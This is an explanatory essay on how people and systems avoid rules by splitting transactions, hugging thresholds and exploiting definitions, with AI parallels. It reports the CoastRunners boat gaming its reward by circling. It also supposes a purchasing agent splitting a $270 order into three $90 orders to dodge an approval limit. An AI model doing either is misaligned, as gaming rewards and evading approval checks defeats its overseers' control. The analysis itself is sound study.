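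Economists call an unusually large number of contracts just below a limit "bunching", but bunching does not prove that anyone is splitting contracts. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) separates two explanations for it, using about 120,000 contracts that Colombian national bodies awarded between 2018 and March 2024. Colombia requires an auction for every purchase, and more complicated auctions above each of two limits. The buyer estimates the value that decides which auction applies.

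Ivars and Olave Cruz give the example of an official who expects a purchase to cost $7,250 when the lower limit is $7,112. The official can put the estimate at $6,900, which they call contract shifting, or split the purchase into two contracts of $4,000. Shifting affects only purchases close to the limit and does not change the number of contracts, whereas splitting increases the number and can involve purchases far above the limit.

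A buyer's limits depend on the size of its budget, so two buyers with nearly equal budgets can face quite different limits. Ivars and Olave Cruz compared such buyers to estimate how the limits changed the distribution of contracts. They also searched for groups of contracts from the same buyer with similar types, dates, values and durations. Shifting was the main response at the lower limit, while splitting seems to have been the main one at the higher limit. Their explanation is that each extra contract requires another auction, which is worth running only if each part can be fairly large. In the inequality above, K is too high relative to the saving when the limit is low.

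They found almost no harm around the lower limit, where manipulation did not reduce the number of bids or increase the number of repeat winners. Their model also implies that splitting benefits the public when the limit is low and harms it when the limit is high. If a rule requires an elaborate auction for a trivial purchase, avoiding the auction may serve the rule's purpose. However, the model assumes honest officials, and Colombian officials could not simply choose a supplier. The result is therefore weak evidence that splitting was harmless in the case of the Spanish kitchen, where the authority awarded all six contracts directly.

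### Rewards for each event

The nearest machine-learning counterpart is a reward that an agent receives each time some event occurs. The boat in *CoastRunners*, the example from *The governance misspecification problem*, earned its points this way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the course has 20 power-ups worth 10 points each and takes two minutes to finish, while a tight circle with three power-ups takes ten seconds. Finishing earns 200 points. Circling for two minutes earns 360, and the boat can keep circling after that. Normally, progress around the course brings the boat to new power-ups, which raise the score. Circling collects power-ups without that progress, so it looks like the same kind of causal Goodhart as a split deposit.

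In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to reward progress without rewarding circles. Designers often add small rewards along the way, called shaping rewards, because an agent that earns something only at the finish may take a very long time to get there. In potential-based shaping, each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, which could be the distance covered so far. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives the extra reward

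F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 1, the extra rewards along a path from s₀ to sₙ are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A closed loop ends where it began, so its total is zero. For example, suppose the boat gains 100 metres three times and then drops back 300. A reward of one point per metre gained gives it 300 points for the loop. Potential-based shaping gives it 300 points on the way out and subtracts 300 on the way back.

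With γ below 1, a loop of n steps earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀) in extra reward, which is not zero by itself. But the loop also delays all later rewards. Over an endless path with bounded potentials, the discounted extra rewards total −Φ(s₀) whether or not the agent takes the loop first, so looping gains it nothing. If the task ends, the designer must give every final state the same potential, usually zero, or the agent may prefer one ending only because of its potential.

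To fix *CoastRunners* with potential-based shaping, the researchers would have had to reward finishing instead of collecting points, and then use the potential to guide the boat round the course. Adding the shaping to the points would not have worked, because it doesn't change the agent's best strategy, which under the points was to circle.

### Keeping a running total

Splitting a path into parts makes no difference under an additive tax, which depends only on the total amount, or under potential-based shaping, which depends only on the first and last states.

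The same cancellation can prevent people from avoiding a non-additive charge by splitting a deposit. If someone has already deposited S and the charge on a new deposit x is T(S + x) − T(S), the charges on all the deposits add up to T of the total. With a flat charge of 500 on totals above 10,000, three deposits of 9,000 cost 0, 500 and 0, the same in total as a single deposit of 27,000. T takes the place of the potential here. Ng, Harada and Russell did not draw this connection, but it follows from the formulas.

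Aggregation rules approximate this method, and so does the step-transaction doctrine, under which courts treat linked steps as one transaction. Both depend on knowing S. A game program has a full record of where the boat has been, but a bank does not know what its customer deposited elsewhere. Ratzlaf later gave cash to three other people so that they could buy checks for him, which also defeats a running total for each customer. If the total restarts every year, people can avoid it by splitting a transaction across two years. Gifts of up to $10,000 per recipient each year were once exempt from gift tax, and Ginsburg mentions in her opinion taxpayers who lawfully gave $10,000 on 31 December and the same again the next day.

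### Escaping a burden and multiplying a gain

People usually split a transaction to avoid a burden, whereas they loop one to multiply a gain. This difference matters little, because a burden is a negative reward, and splitting can also multiply a gain. For example, if a grant scheme pays up to 5,000 per application, someone who divides a 20,000 project into four applications can claim up to 20,000 instead of 5,000.

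More importantly, splitting divides a fixed total. Ratzlaf's checks could not add up to more than his cash, and he could never avoid more than the burden on the whole sum. Each circle gave the boat new scoring events, so only the length of the game limited its score. The boat also abandoned the race, while the Spanish authority still bought its kitchen. Looping is therefore more like breeding cobras for a reward than like structuring, although rewards and charges that depend only on totals prevent both looping and structuring.

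A closer counterpart to structuring would be an AI agent that faces a limit on each action. A purchasing agent that needs approval for any order above $100, for example, might buy $270 worth of equipment in three orders of $90. The inequality for splitting applies here without a change of sign. The agent's developer could add up the orders more easily than a bank could trace Ratzlaf's checks, unless several agents placed the orders through separate accounts.

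## Staying just below a threshold

A firm can escape a rule for large firms without splitting up if it stops growing, or claims to have stopped, just below the threshold. This threshold-hugging depends on a single number, such as headcount or revenue. Economists use the word "notch" for a cutoff at which a fixed burden begins. A firm that crosses a notch by one employee bears the whole burden at once, so firms just above it have the most to gain from being slightly smaller.

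### Who stays below the cutoff

Suppose that a law imposes duties costing F a year on every firm with more than c employees. Each firm also has a preferred size n, the number of people it would employ if the law did not exist. Employing fewer people costs it some profit, very little at first and then more as the gap widens. A quadratic cost has this shape, so let the cost of staying at c be

(k/2)(n − c)²,

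where k sets how fast the loss grows. A firm that prefers to be larger than c can keep its preferred size and pay F, or it can stay at c and lose some profit. Staying at c is cheaper when (k/2)(n − c)² < F, which means

n − c < √(2F/k).

If F = 20,000 and k = 400, the right-hand side is √100, or 10 employees. The table below sets c at 49.

| Preferred size | Cost of staying at 49 | Cost of the duties | Cheaper choice |
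|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 20,000 | Stay at 49 |
| 54 | 5,000 | 20,000 | Stay at 49 |
| 58 | 16,200 | 20,000 | Stay at 49 |
| 59 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Either |
| 62 | 33,800 | 20,000 | Grow to 62 |

Staying just below the threshold is hard to eliminate because the range depends on the square root of the burden. If the legislature cuts the burden by three quarters, to 5,000, the range only halves, to 5 employees. Even with a burden of 300, the firm that prefers 50 employees would stay at 49, because giving up one employee costs it only 200.

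The legislature could instead phase the burden in, for example by charging 2,000 for each employee above 49. Economists call this a kink. A firm then shrinks by up to 2,000/k, or 5 employees, so only firms that prefer 50 to 54 shrink to exactly 49. The drawback is that every larger firm also shrinks by 5, whereas the notch doesn't affect a firm that prefers 500.

### Counting the firms that moved

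Economists can use the distribution of firm sizes to estimate how many firms changed size because of a cutoff, even though they can't observe the size each firm would have chosen without it. They leave out the data near the cutoff, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and extend it through the omitted range to estimate the distribution without the cutoff. They then compare the actual distribution with the curve to measure the excess of firms just below the cutoff, called bunching, and the shortfall above it, called missing mass.

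Suppose 100 firms prefer each size. With the notch in the table, 1,000 firms have 49 employees and none has between 50 and 58. The excess and the shortfall are both 900. Dividing 900 by the 100 firms expected at each size gives 9, which is how many employees the firms that moved furthest gave up.

Real distributions never have such a clean hole. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) used tax records from Pakistan to turn this problem into a source of information. An earlier version, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), gives fuller figures, based on about a million returns a year from 2006 to 2008.

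In Pakistan, a taxpayer's rate applied to her entire income, not just the part above a bracket's lower limit, so the tax owed jumped at the start of every bracket. Such a jump is called a notch. At 300,000 rupees the rate for self-employed people rose by 2.5 percentage points, which added at least 7,500 rupees to the tax. Someone who earned 305,000 therefore kept less than someone who earned 300,000. Nobody who understood the schedule and could easily adjust her income would choose to earn just over 300,000, however much or little she liked working.

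Many people stayed in such ranges anyway. Among the self-employed, between 50% and 80% of those whom Kleven and Waseem would have expected there without the notch had not moved, and among wage earners about 90% had not. Experienced filers made this mistake less often, which suggests that some people didn't know about the notch. We can also use the share who stayed to estimate how much bunching there would be if everyone with a reason to move did so. If half of them don't move, the observed bunching is half of that amount. On this basis, bunching would be two to five times larger among the self-employed and ten times larger among wage earners if everyone responded.

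Round numbers are another complication, because almost 60% of self-employed people reported their income in whole thousands and the notches were at round numbers too. Kleven and Waseem used the peaks at round numbers without a notch, such as 250,000, to estimate how many people would have reported the notch income anyway, and still found large excesses.

The strongest evidence that the notches caused the bunching comes from a 2008 reform. It gave wage earners an alternative schedule that in effect removed the old notches, and the bunching at those incomes disappeared.

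People can bunch heavily below a threshold even if they are not very sensitive to tax. Kleven and Waseem estimate that a self-employed person earns only 0.1% to 0.3% less when the share she keeps of an extra rupee falls by 1%. The bunching was large because a notch is such a strong incentive.

Bunching is often spread out instead of forming a sharp spike, and a newer method accounts for this. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, by Anagol, Davids and colleagues, assumes that people get only occasional opportunities to change their income, so they cannot always reach the exact amount they want. The paper's simulations suggest that the usual methods may underestimate responses while appearing too precise. In South African tax records, people and firms seem to treat the point where tax first becomes payable as a notch, although it is only a kink, so beliefs about a cutoff can matter as much as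 the law itself.

### French firms with 49 employees

France has a notch much like the one in the worked example. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, create a profit-sharing plan, and report monthly on its employment contracts. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimate that these and other duties cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

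They used the fact that the number of firms normally falls with size in a regular way, known as a power law. Among French manufacturers in 2000, there were too many firms from about 46 employees to 49, and then a sharp drop at 50. The regular pattern resumed at around 59, but at a lower level than before. Garicano and colleagues infer from the lower level that the duties also cost more for each additional worker, since a purely fixed burden would not keep shrinking firms that had already accepted it. (The gap is as wide as in the worked example, but the resemblance is loose because the burden in their model grows with the firm.)

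Firms with 49 employees were also more likely than slightly smaller or larger firms to stay the same size. About 12% of them had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

The bunching is plain in the data, but to estimate its cost, Garicano and colleagues have to assume how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows. Different assumptions give an implied tax of anywhere from 0.7% to 5.9%. Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if French wages can't fully adjust, and at 1.3% if they can. These figures don't count any benefits of the duties. Garicano and colleagues looked for signs that workers valued the duties enough to accept lower pay at firms above the line and found none, but they acknowledge that society may gain in other ways, such as through fewer accidents.

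### Smaller firms or smaller figures

A bulge in the number of firms reporting 49 employees can mean that firms employ fewer people or that they declare fewer. Telling the two apart requires a second measurement that the firm has less reason or less ability to falsify.

Kleven and Waseem used the wages that employers reported as a second measurement for wage earners in Pakistan. They compared bunching in these wages with bunching in taxable income and concluded that about two thirds of the response was real.

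Garicano and colleagues compared the average headcounts that French firms declared in their tax accounts with payroll records that list individual workers. The drop at 50 is less clear in the payroll data. Some firms may have declared 49 workers and employed more, but the difference could also come from definitions, since the tax figure averages four dates and the payroll count used only 31 December. In a 2022 French policy brief, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda, Flavien Moreau and Vladimir Pecheu also compared declared headcounts with payroll records, and attributed much of the bulge to under-reporting.

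Garicano and colleagues doubt that misreporting explains much, because workers are harder to hide than revenue and France had 2,190 labour inspectors in 2009, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. Annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 just below the threshold, and investment per worker peaked there, which suggests that firms used overtime and machines instead of hiring. Misreporting could also contribute to the investment peak, because a firm that employs 55 workers and declares 49 would appear to invest more per worker. Some of the French response is probably real, but the bulge in the tax accounts overstates how many firms stayed small.

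In Spain, false figures seem to matter more. Since 1995, a special unit of the tax authority has monitored firms with annual revenue above €6 million. These firms face the same taxes and reporting requirements as smaller ones, but the unit has more auditors per taxpayer, and its auditors are more experienced. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms bunched below €6 million. A 2015 version of the paper gives fuller figures, covering 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. Firms near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, and those that bunched reduced it by between €276,000 and €520,000.

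Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez then looked at the spending that firms reported. If the firms bunching below the limit had really cut their output, they would be more productive than other firms with the same revenue, so they would spend less on materials and wages per euro of sales. Both kinds of spending would then be higher as a share of revenue just above the limit, where those productive firms are missing. Wages were higher there, but materials were sharply lower. This fits firms below the limit overstating their purchases to save value-added and profits tax, and understating wages to save payroll tax. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez do not claim that the pattern measures a causal effect, only that real cuts in output could not produce it on their own.

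Two other results support this reading. Firms did not visibly bunch below the separate revenue limit for a profits tax rate 5 percentage points lower, so they reacted to auditors and not to a large tax cut. The response was also strongest in industries such as metal manufacturing, where auditors can catch more because most customers are businesses that keep records, and weakest among restaurants and shops. Much of the Spanish bunching is therefore evasion, even though it looks the same on a graph as firms lawfully choosing not to grow.

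### When the cutoff moves

Researchers can also study what happens when a legislature moves the cutoff, rather than looking for a bulge just below it. American firms must notify the antitrust agencies before they complete a large merger. Stapp (2019) describes in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* how the notification threshold jumped from $15 million to $50 million in 2001. Illegal mergers remained illegal, but the agencies no longer automatically heard about deals between those values.

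In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared the newly exempt deals with other deals before and after the change. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes nearly all of the rise to firms responding to the reduced scrutiny.

According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), the case for exempting small deals assumes that they seldom threaten competition. Wollmann objects that a cheap acquisition can greatly affect competition in a segmented industry. A patient who needs dialysis several times a week can't travel far for it, so a company that buys the only other clinic in town may eliminate all local competition for a modest price. He later studied dialysis acquisitions from 1996 to 2017 in *How to Get Away with Merger*, which gives the current exemption limit as $134 million. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market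 Competition* says that the vast majority of American mergers escape antitrust review.

The 2019 result does not measure how the additional mergers affected prices, which is the reservation in Stapp's title. It also differs in kind from the French case. A company that buys a rival already worth $20 million has picked a target whose price is a poor guide to market power, without shrinking anything, so the effect is regressional. It would be threshold-hugging if the company agreed a price of $49 million for a rival worth $55 million and paid the rest in some other form.

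### The broken link

Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss staying just below a threshold, so classifying it requires inference from their definitions. The effect is causal, because firms stay below the threshold by changing the figure that the law measures. Which causal link they break depends on whether the change is real. The effect isn't extremal, because a firm with 49 employees is ordinary and the legislature certainly had such firms in mind.

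A profitable firm normally hires more people, and the tax form normally records how many it has. If a firm actually keeps its headcount at 49 to avoid having to set up a works council, its headcount no longer reflects its resources. This is an intermediary intervention if the legislature chose headcount as a sign of which firms can afford a works council, since the firm is as able to afford one as before. A firm that employs 55 people and declares 49 is engaging in metric manipulation, because the record no longer reflects the headcount, and also in evasion.

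A firm that really shrinks to stay below a threshold may not defeat the rule. If the legislature thinks that a group of 50 workers needs formal representation and a group of 49 can manage without it, a firm that stays at 49 has no group that the rule was meant for. There are fewer jobs because of the rule, but headcount still accurately measures what the legislature cared about. Similarly, a driver who slows from 65 to 54 miles an hour because the limit is 55 is staying just below a threshold, but she still makes the road safer.

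### Strategic classification

Machine-learning researchers study nearly the same problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues, introduced it and linked it to Goodhart's law. An institution, such as a bank, publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects people based on measured features. People can change their features with some effort or expense, and they do so if acceptance is worth more to them than that effort or expense. The institution has to choose a classifier that will still be accurate after people have responded to it.

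With one feature, a threshold and a quadratic cost, this is the same as the notch model, with F as the value of being accepted. Everyone within √(2F/k) of the threshold moves just far enough to cross it.

The institution can respond by moving the threshold by the same distance. In the worked example, the legislature wants to cover every firm that would prefer more than 49 employees. If it applies the duties above 39, a firm that prefers 50 would have to give up 11 employees to escape, at a cost of 24,200, so it accepts the duties. Firms that prefer 40 to 48, which the legislature never meant to cover, escape by shrinking to 39. The rule now sorts firms almost perfectly, but the cost of shrinking has moved from the firms that were avoiding the duties to these smaller ones. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Smita Milli, John Miller and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point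 that when an institution guards against gaming in this way, qualified people must spend money or effort to prove that they qualify.

Some changes are improvements, though the discussion so far treats them all as gaming. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), John Miller, Smita Milli and Moritz Hardt separate the two by asking whether the changed feature causes the outcome the institution cares about. A student who learns algebra to pass an entrance test has improved, while one who memorizes leaked answers has gamed the test. The driver who slows down has also improved in this sense. Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. Data on who succeeded in the past are not enough on their own, because a feature can predict success without causing it.

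A legislature likewise can tell from a bulge just below a limit that people responded, but not whether they did what it hoped. To judge that, it has to know whether the thing it measures causes the harm it wants to prevent.

Improvement can even make a threshold easier to set. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), by Idan Attias, Avrim Blum and colleagues, gives the example of a hiring test. Suppose people who score above some unknown mark will do the job well, and everyone can slightly improve their real skill. An employer who sets the pass mark a little too high makes no mistakes, because the competent people just below it improve enough to pass. If people could game the test but not improve their skill, some who passed would be incompetent.

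### Do models stop at the pass mark?

In strategic classification, people respond to a model's threshold. Developers can also train a model to respond to a threshold, by giving it a reward that depends only on whether it passes. Scoring above the pass mark then earns no more reward, just as a firm with 49 employees gains no further legal benefit by shrinking to 45.

However, the French firm stays at 49 employees because the law discourages it from growing further, while its business gives it a reason not to shrink. Nothing comparable keeps down the score of a model trained only to pass. Its score also varies between attempts, so if its average equals the pass mark, it fails about half the time, and training will keep raising the average.

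Developers often supply a counterforce in the form of a penalty on the KL divergence, which keeps the trained model close to the original. If scores are normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation σ, and training moves their average from m₀ to m, the divergence between the two distributions of scores is

(m − m₀)² / 2σ²,

which is the same quadratic as the firm's cost of shrinking. Suppose that the average starts at 40, the standard deviation is 5 and the pass mark is 50. Training maximizes the chance of passing minus the penalty, which is a weight multiplied by the divergence.

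| Weight on the penalty | Final average score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 56.6 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 60.6 | 98% |

A weaker penalty lets the model build up a larger safety margin. On this reasoning, trained models should finish somewhat above a pass mark, and closest to it when extra quality is heavily penalized and their scores vary little. This prediction comes from arithmetic about an idealized model. Researchers could test it by plotting trained models' scores around a pass mark, as economists do with firms, but there seems to be no published study of this kind.

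An agent can also learn to avoid a region where it is often penalized. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes an agent that was supposed to learn to cross a room. Each attempt ended if the agent left the permitted area, and its designer had set no penalty for leaving. Penalties inside the area were common and rewards were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once and score zero. This resembles a firm that decides not to grow because growth would bring new legal duties before it brought profits.

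### Training-compute thresholds

AI developers also face notches. *The governance misspecification problem* describes the best-known American one, set by Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

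There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has kept a training run just below one of these limits. That is not very reassuring, because this would be hard to detect with the methods in this section. Kleven and Waseem had a million tax returns a year, but few models come near the limits, and developers seldom publish exact figures for their training runs.

The notch model gives some reason to expect that developers whose plans only slightly exceed a limit will cut them to stay just below it. Trimming a training run by 2% would probably reduce capability very little, so avoiding even a modest burden could justify the cut. A developer that wants ten times the limit would have to give up far more capability, and would probably accept the duties instead.

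As training becomes more efficient, capable models will fall below a fixed threshold even if no one is trying to avoid it. *The governance misspecification problem* reports that the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Nvidia modified two of the chips that developers use to train AI models so that they would comply with American export limits. A year after setting those limits, the US Commerce Department extended them to the modified chips and brought the new rule into force in less than a week. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a cutoff, she would control it "the very next day". A regulator that moves this fast makes staying just below a threshold less valuable, because the firm pays for the redesign and may benefit from the exemption only briefly.

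Staying just below a threshold has a very close counterpart in strategic classification, where people adjust to a threshold set by a model. The same inequality determines who moves, and whether a response is harmful again depends on whether the measured feature causes the outcome. The parallel is looser when models are the avoiders. A pass-or-fail reward gives a model no reason to do better than the pass mark, but the model would stay close to that mark only if something also discouraged it from doing better, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

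## Designing something the definition did not foresee

Some avoiders find or build something that the drafters of a rule had never seen, unlike a firm that stops at 49 employees, which is still an ordinary firm. A legal definition usually works on the cases its drafters knew, but people looking for an advantage have a reason to move to cases where it doesn't. This pattern fits Manheim and Garrabrant's account of extremal Goodhart, though they do not discuss legal definitions.

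If someone builds the new thing to escape the rule, the effect is also causal, as it was for the restaurant that became a delivery kitchen.

### Two ways to fail on a new case

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two types. In model insufficiency, the proxy simplifies a relationship that is the same everywhere, and the part it leaves out is small in ordinary cases. Suppose the goal is G = s − 0.1s², and a regulator who has only seen values of s between 0 and 1 uses the metric M = s. The error never exceeds 0.1 within that range, but at s = 10, M is 10 and G is zero.

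In a change of regime, a different process takes over beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and

G = M + y where M > a.

Here a is the boundary, and x and y are the gaps between goal and metric on either side of it. The paper's example is the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Someone who studied only that layer could describe the relationship there perfectly and still know nothing about y.

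A legislature can fix the first problem, but not the second, by thinking more carefully about known facts. A Soviet missile of the 1960s is an example of the first, and a portable music player of the 1990s is an example of the second.

### A weapon that came down before completing an orbit

The Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1967, bans nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The wording distinguished between two familiar ideas, a ballistic missile that rises and falls without entering orbit and a bomb on a satellite that would circle the Earth until someone brought it down.

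The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System fell between them, since its warhead would come down before completing a circuit of the Earth. *The governance misspecification problem* argues that an object is not in orbit until it has gone round at least once, so the system did not break the treaty. It still gave the Soviet Union a way to strike from space and avoid the American early warning system.

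The physics is the same whether a warhead completes a tenth of an orbit or ten orbits. The drafters used a yes-or-no term for something that varies continuously, and the term worked as long as every weapon was near one end of the range. This is model insufficiency, since the drafters already knew enough to consider weapons in the middle.

A warhead at orbital speed would keep circling if its braking rocket failed, so an engineer might well call it "in orbit" from the start. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, still accepted the narrower reading when he announced the system in November 1967. Soviet engineers had begun work on the missile several years before the treaty, so they did not design it around the treaty's wording. The Soviet Union may instead have agreed to wording that allowed the missile.

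The United States responded by extending its early warning system. In 1979 the two countries agreed to a treaty that banned fractional orbital missiles by name, but the US Senate never ratified it.

### The Rio music player

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992, when it expected digital tape recorders to become common in American homes. The act let consumers copy music for themselves but required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties and build in a system that limited copies of copies.

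In 1998 the recording industry's trade association sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, O’Scannlain (1999) analyzed three definitions in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*.

1. The duties applied only to a "digital audio recording device", which must be able to make a "digital audio copied recording".
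2. Such a copy must reproduce a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast.
3. A digital musical recording is an object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them. The Act excludes any object that holds computer programs.

The Rio copied music only from a computer's hard drive. A hard drive holds programs, so it is not a digital musical recording, and the Rio was therefore not a digital audio recording device. The industry also argued that the Rio could copy a transmission indirectly, if someone recorded a broadcast and loaded it onto a computer. O'Scannlain rejected this too, partly because the law would then have covered second-hand copies of a broadcast but not direct ones.

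In 1992 the exclusion of hard drives cost the music industry very little. One compact disc held enough data to fill hundreds of floppy disks, and until shortly before the case, downloading a single song took hours. The MP3 format then made audio files about twelve times smaller, and people began to keep music on their computers. A Senate report had listed the objects in which people normally bought songs, including discs, cassettes and long-playing albums. This is a change of regime, because the list was accurate until people began to obtain music differently.

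The lower court had warned that any manufacturer could now escape the Act by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain replied that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Diamond had submitted a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations, who said the computer industry would have opposed the bill without the exclusion. Congress therefore had computers in mind, but it probably did not expect them to replace the tape deck.

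Whether the Rio defeated the Act's purpose is also open to dispute. O'Scannlain thought the main purpose was to protect personal copying, and that the Rio served it. He added that the required copying limits would have achieved nothing, because MP3 files carried no copyright codes and the system would have treated each file as an original. "The governance misspecification problem" gives more weight to the aim of preventing serial copying, and concludes that Congress failed completely. The clearest loss is the royalties, which Congress required in exchange for allowing home copying and which Diamond did not have to pay.

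Nothing in the opinion suggests that Diamond designed the Rio to avoid the Act, but the definition still failed to cover it and went on to exclude other new products. *I'm in Love with My Car*, a post by the law firm FKKS, describes a later case about car stereos that copied compact discs onto a built-in hard drive. The court ruled that the Act did not cover the stereos because the drive also stored programs.

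### Drugs that are not on the list

Sellers of new psychoactive substances search for gaps more deliberately. Drug laws traditionally name the substances they ban, and a chemist can often change a molecule slightly without removing its effect.

Legislatures have tried describing whole families of chemicals instead. In April 2010 Britain banned mephedrone, a stimulant then on open sale, together with related compounds built around a single ring of six carbon atoms. Sellers soon offered naphyrone, which has two fused rings in the same position and so fell outside the description. Britain banned naphyrone that July. (Chemists who tested products sold under its trade name, NRG-1, found that many contained banned drugs, so some of the apparent avoidance was evasion.)

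American researchers had already described naphyrone in a 2006 paper on possible medicines, so nobody had to invent it to get around the definition. A seller who picks an existing drug from a journal produces an extremal Goodhart effect but not a causal one. Commissioning a new molecule makes the effect causal as well, because the seller is also intervening. In both cases the definition is too simple, because it describes a drug's structure while the legislature cares about what the drug does to people.

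The European Union Drugs Agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new psychoactive substances at the end of 2024, according to its *European Drug Report 2025*. Of these, 47 had first appeared in Europe that year, compared with 101 in 2014. The total shows how many drugs can exist outside a list of controlled substances, but not how many of them someone chose because they were not on it. The fall in first appearances since 2014 could reflect better laws, a saturated market, or changes in where manufacturers operate.

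Some countries now define drugs more loosely. A 1986 American law covers chemicals "substantially similar" to certain banned ones if the seller intends people to consume them, which is one reason sellers labelled packets "not for human consumption". Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 covers anything that can produce a psychoactive effect, but exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. A new structure alone does not put a molecule outside a definition like this, but the definition is so broad that the law's scope depends heavily on the exemptions.

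### Action figures with claws

Disputes about a definition do not always involve something new. Toy Biz imported Marvel action figures from China, and Judge Ridgway, in an earlier opinion in the case, put the number in dispute at about 90. In 1994 the American tariff was 12% on "dolls representing only human beings" and 6.8% on toys representing animals or non-human creatures, a difference of $5,200 on a $100,000 shipment.

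In *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (Barzilay 2003), Toy Biz argued that its figures were not dolls because they had tentacles, claws and wings. It also relied on the tariff's explanatory notes, which put angels, devils and robots in the lower-duty category even if they looked mostly human. Customs answered that the figures had human faces, muscles and clothes, and that a few claws or robotic arms did not turn them into something else. Barzilay ruled that a doll must clearly represent a human being, so the disputed figures were not dolls, although a separate item called Jumpsie was.

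Unlike Ford, which put temporary seats in its vans, Toy Biz did not need to change its product, because Marvel had already given its characters claws and wings for the sake of the stories. The notes also show that the tariff's drafters had already considered partly human toys. The figures lay in what Hart would have called the penumbra of a word, and the dispute was about ambiguity, not extremal Goodhart. The answer might be different for a company that added a tail to an ordinary doll to save 5.2 percentage points. Under the 2002 tariff, no company could save duty this way because all toys entered duty-free.

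### Rare transactions that become common

In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the tax scholar David Weisbach gives a general explanation for gaps like these. Drafters write rules to fit common transactions, because working out the right treatment of every rare one would not be worth the effort. Planners then look for rare transactions that the rules treat too generously, and make them common. Levmore's reply, *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), summarizes the result: "Slightly underinclusive rules become grotesquely so."

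Suppose that ten people a year carry out an unusual transaction for ordinary business reasons, and each pays 5,000 too little tax. The treasury loses 50,000 a year, so it reasonably declines to spend 1 million on drafting a special rule. If advisers then sell the transaction to 1,000 clients who each save 1 million, the loss is 1 billion. The original estimate was correct only as long as nobody searched the rule for ways to save tax.

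Son of BOSS, a tax shelter of the late 1990s, depended, for example, on the definition of a "liability". A partner's basis is roughly what the tax system treats her as having invested, and she can claim a loss if she gives up her share of the partnership for less. Her basis goes up when she puts in cash and goes down when the partnership takes over her liabilities. Promoters relied on earlier decisions that did not count some uncertain obligations as liabilities. That treatment is defensible for an obligation that may never fall due, but the shelter applied it to one that certainly would.

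1. An investor borrows government bonds and sells them for $10 million. She must later return identical bonds.
2. She transfers the $10 million to a partnership, which also takes over the obligation to return the bonds.
3. The partnership spends the $10 million on identical bonds and returns them to the lender.
4. She gives up her share of the partnership, which is now worth nothing, and claims a loss.

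The table below leaves out fees and changes in the price of the bonds, and assumes that she has other gains taxed at 20%.

| | Obligation counts as a liability | Obligation does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash put in | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Subtracted for the obligation | $10,000,000 | $0 |
| Basis | $0 | $10,000,000 |
| Value of her share at the end | $0 | $0 |
| Loss claimed | $0 | $10,000,000 |
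| Tax saved | $0 | $2,000,000 |

She has lost no money in either column. Few people would do this without a tax reason, but in March 2005 the IRS announced that more than 1,100 taxpayers had joined its settlement programme for the shelter and it had collected over $3.2 billion.

The Son of BOSS case supports Weisbach's claim that planners make rare transactions common. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the case is famous for its size and nobody can count the shelters that officials never found. It also does not show how well the liability rule worked for ordinary partnerships.

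Weisbach would back up precise rules with vague anti-abuse rules. Levmore suggests hiding part of the rule instead. A government could announce that investors must hold an asset for somewhere between three months and five years to qualify for a lower rate, and reveal the exact period only after the tax year ends. *Goodhart Taxonomy* similarly suggests keeping the metric secret to counter adversarial Goodhart, though it says this is unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary.

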